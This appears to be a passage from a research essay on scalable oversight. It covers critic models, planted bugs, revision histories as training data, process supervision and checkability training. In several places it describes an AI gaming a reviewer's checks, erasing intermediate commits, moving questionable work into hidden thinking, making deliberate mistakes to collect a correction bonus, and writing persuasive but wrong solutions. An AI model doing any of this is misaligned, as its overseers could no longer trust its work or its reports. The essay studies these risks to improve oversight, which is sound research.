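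Critic models have since come into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding agents now produce more code than people can review thoroughly. In a talk on this work, Trębacz reports that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't show whether the reviewer catches most of the serious bugs. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

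A critic may not have to be as capable as the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved the work of stronger ones during and after training. The proposed explanation is that a weak critic doesn't need to know the right answer, because a critique that isn't misleading can be enough to make the stronger model use what it already knows. If this holds for people too, an editor's comment on a draft might be more useful for training than the editor's rewrite.

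How the task describes the work also seems to matter. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about an assistant's behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.907 when the questions were about "the assistant" and 0.877 when it answered in the first person. The difference is small, but it fits the earlier finding that models criticise an error more readily when someone else appears to have made it.

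### Making planted flaws natural

Researchers can also plant flaws to measure how well supervision works, even when nobody knows which work is correct. Leike reasons that the original answer may be good or bad, but the version with a deliberate flaw is probably worse, so an overseer should be able to tell them apart.

Suppose that reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted flaws in a program and also find 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the program started with about 50 natural flaws and 10 remain. If natural flaws are harder to find and reviewers catch only 40% of them, the program started with 100 and 60 remain. The estimate of remaining flaws therefore depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble natural ones, and Leike says it is "quite difficult to make it natural". Differences between the two can also affect training, and CriticGPT learned not to report many types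 of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

Language models can plant flaws more cheaply than contractors, but the flaws are not always convincing. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs from GPT-4 that were obviously planted, including a variable with the value "bug introduction". The researchers instead paired accepted and rejected solutions to the same programming problems, kept the pairs that were at least 70% alike, and trained a model to write the diff that turns the correct program into the faulty one.

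Real revision histories can serve the same purpose. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) uses 5,007 bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had left in released code. Each example pairs a faulty function with its corrected version, and the model learns to turn the corrected version back into the faulty one. A model trained this way only has to learn from human records what people's mistakes look like, not how to correct its own.

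An overseer of AI systems needs examples of AI mistakes. *Tricky²* (2026) acknowledges that natural errors from language models would be more realistic than planted ones, but says that collecting them at scale is infeasible, partly because records often don't show which code a model wrote. One solution is to let models make mistakes by accident. In *BugPilot* (2025), researchers asked an AI agent to add a feature to a project and kept the cases in which it broke something. These accidental bugs were harder for three models to fix than bugs the agent had planted. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) similarly turns an agent's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix.

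Wu and colleagues' results suggest that planted flaws must occur where models tend to go wrong, as well as look natural. For *BuggyMLE* (2026), a machine learning practitioner examined 30 planted bugs and judged 27 of them plausible in a real project, but plausibility alone may not be enough.

### A trail that people can inspect

Overseers could read the record of changes themselves instead of training another model. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes a similar argument, distinguishing between judging a system by its results and judging whether each step makes sense. Its example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help someone. The system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unsuitable ones and summarise the rest. An overseer who can't tell whether the final advice is right might still notice that the system had kept a study with no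 control group.

Ought gives two main reasons to prefer supervising the process rather than the results. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce results too late to learn from. And a capable system trained on results may find ways to make them look better than they are. Ought concedes that systems trained only on results have overtaken more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, so developers may have to give up some performance to supervise the process.

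A revision history offers part of what Ought wants. If version control software computes the diff, the list of changed lines is accurate even when the model's summary of them isn't. A reviewer can also see the order of the changes and find the one that introduced a problem.

A diff shows the result of a step but not the reasoning behind it. It can also leave out the code that shows why a change is wrong. Trębacz reports that in the work at OpenAI, an automated reviewer with access to the whole repository did clearly better than one that saw only the diff. An agent that can squash its commits could remove intermediate versions, so the log would have to be somewhere the agent can't edit it.

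In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), Steven Byrnes questions whether supervising visible steps counts as supervising the process. Byrnes imagines an AI system designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It thinks, prints a step, thinks again and prints the next step. Each printed step, like each commit in a revision history, looks like part of a process but is also the outcome of thinking that nobody can see.

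Byrnes then examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky that accepts hidden thinking. People judge some of the proposed steps before the system carries them out, and each judgement trains only the thinking that led to that step. The system therefore gets no reward for the success of a harmful action, but it does get one for proposing steps that look better than they are. Karnofsky replies that this is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI system escaping control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

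Byrnes's larger objection is that a system unable to learn from the consequences of its actions may not be able to do anything important. The objection depends on Byrnes's expectation that future systems will learn much as human brains do, and Byrnes says that the conclusion may not apply to language models. The exchange contains arguments but no experiments.

### Errors that nobody caught

All three uses share a weakness. Revision histories record only errors that somebody noticed, but an overseer most needs help with the errors that people miss.

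Suppose a project contains 700 obvious errors and 300 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones:

| Type of error | Total | Caught and fixed | Still in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Subtle | 300 | 30 | 270 |

Subtle errors make up less than 5% of the fixes in the history but 79% of the errors that remain. A critic trained on the history would mostly learn to find the kinds of errors that people already find. A reward model could be affected more directly, because if an edit introduces a subtle error that nobody notices, the faulty version gets the label "better".

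There is some evidence for this bias. McAleese and colleagues found that natural bugs a human rater had already caught were less severe and easier to find than planted ones. Negara and colleagues found that short-lived errors are often missing too. *Model See, Model Do?* warns that bug fixes collected from repositories may over-represent bugs that survived through several versions.

Developers could train critics on planted flaws that are harder to find than the ones people catch. Researchers have partly tested this with CriticGPT, which trained on bugs that contractors had deliberately made difficult. It found real problems in answers that a person had called flawless. But the contractors still had to think of the bugs, so critics trained this way might miss kinds of errors that nobody has thought of. The test on competition code also shows that they can fail on hard problems.

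Another reply is that revision histories contain some errors that readers missed for years. Developers could give these late discoveries more weight in training, then test the critic on old code with bugs that people found only after its training data ended. If the critic found them too, that would be good evidence that it can catch errors that the people it learned from miss. None of the studies described here ran this test.

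### When the work is tidied for the overseer

Better self-correction could also make supervision harder. Suppose an agent writes a script that would delete a company's backups, notices the danger and rewrites the script before anyone sees it. The company is better off, but the people supervising the agent never learn about the first version, and they might give the agent more freedom than they would have if they had seen it.

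Overseers could preserve the evidence by saving every draft outside the model's control. People can't read everything, so they would probably need a critic to search the drafts. Training against what the critic finds could teach the model to keep its drafts clean and do the questionable part of the work in its hidden thinking. Overseers could avoid this by reading the drafts without using them in training, but they would lose a useful training signal. These proposals are plausible, but none of the studies described here tested them on revision histories. Researchers have tested confessions, which can restore some of the missing evidence, but mostly about faults that the model recognises.

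Rewarding a model for showing its corrections could make the record misleading in a different way. The model can gain by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it, as SCoRe's improvement bonus illustrates.

Revision may also make work more convincing without making it more correct. If a model revises an essay until a judge approves, it might fix a false claim, or it might keep the claim and word it more confidently. An experiment that Leike describes shows that training can make errors harder to spot even when the reward is for correctness. A model was trained to solve school maths problems, and people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. People's judgments became less accurate as the model's training went on.

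The same experiment tested a remedy called checkability training, which uses three models. An honest prover is trained to write correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and a sneaky prover is trained to write wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier is trained to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As this training went on, people who had taken no part in it judged the solutions more accurately and in less time.

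This is the best-tested reply to the worry about persuasion, but it required problems with known answers. The honest prover was also much less accurate than the model was when trained only to be correct. Leike thinks the mistake was to make the model do all its thinking in the solution that the verifier had to check. The suggested fix, which the team hadn't tried, is to let the model think on its own first and then write a clear solution. That would probably make the solution easier to check, but it would also hide the model's earlier mistakes unless overseers could read that thinking.
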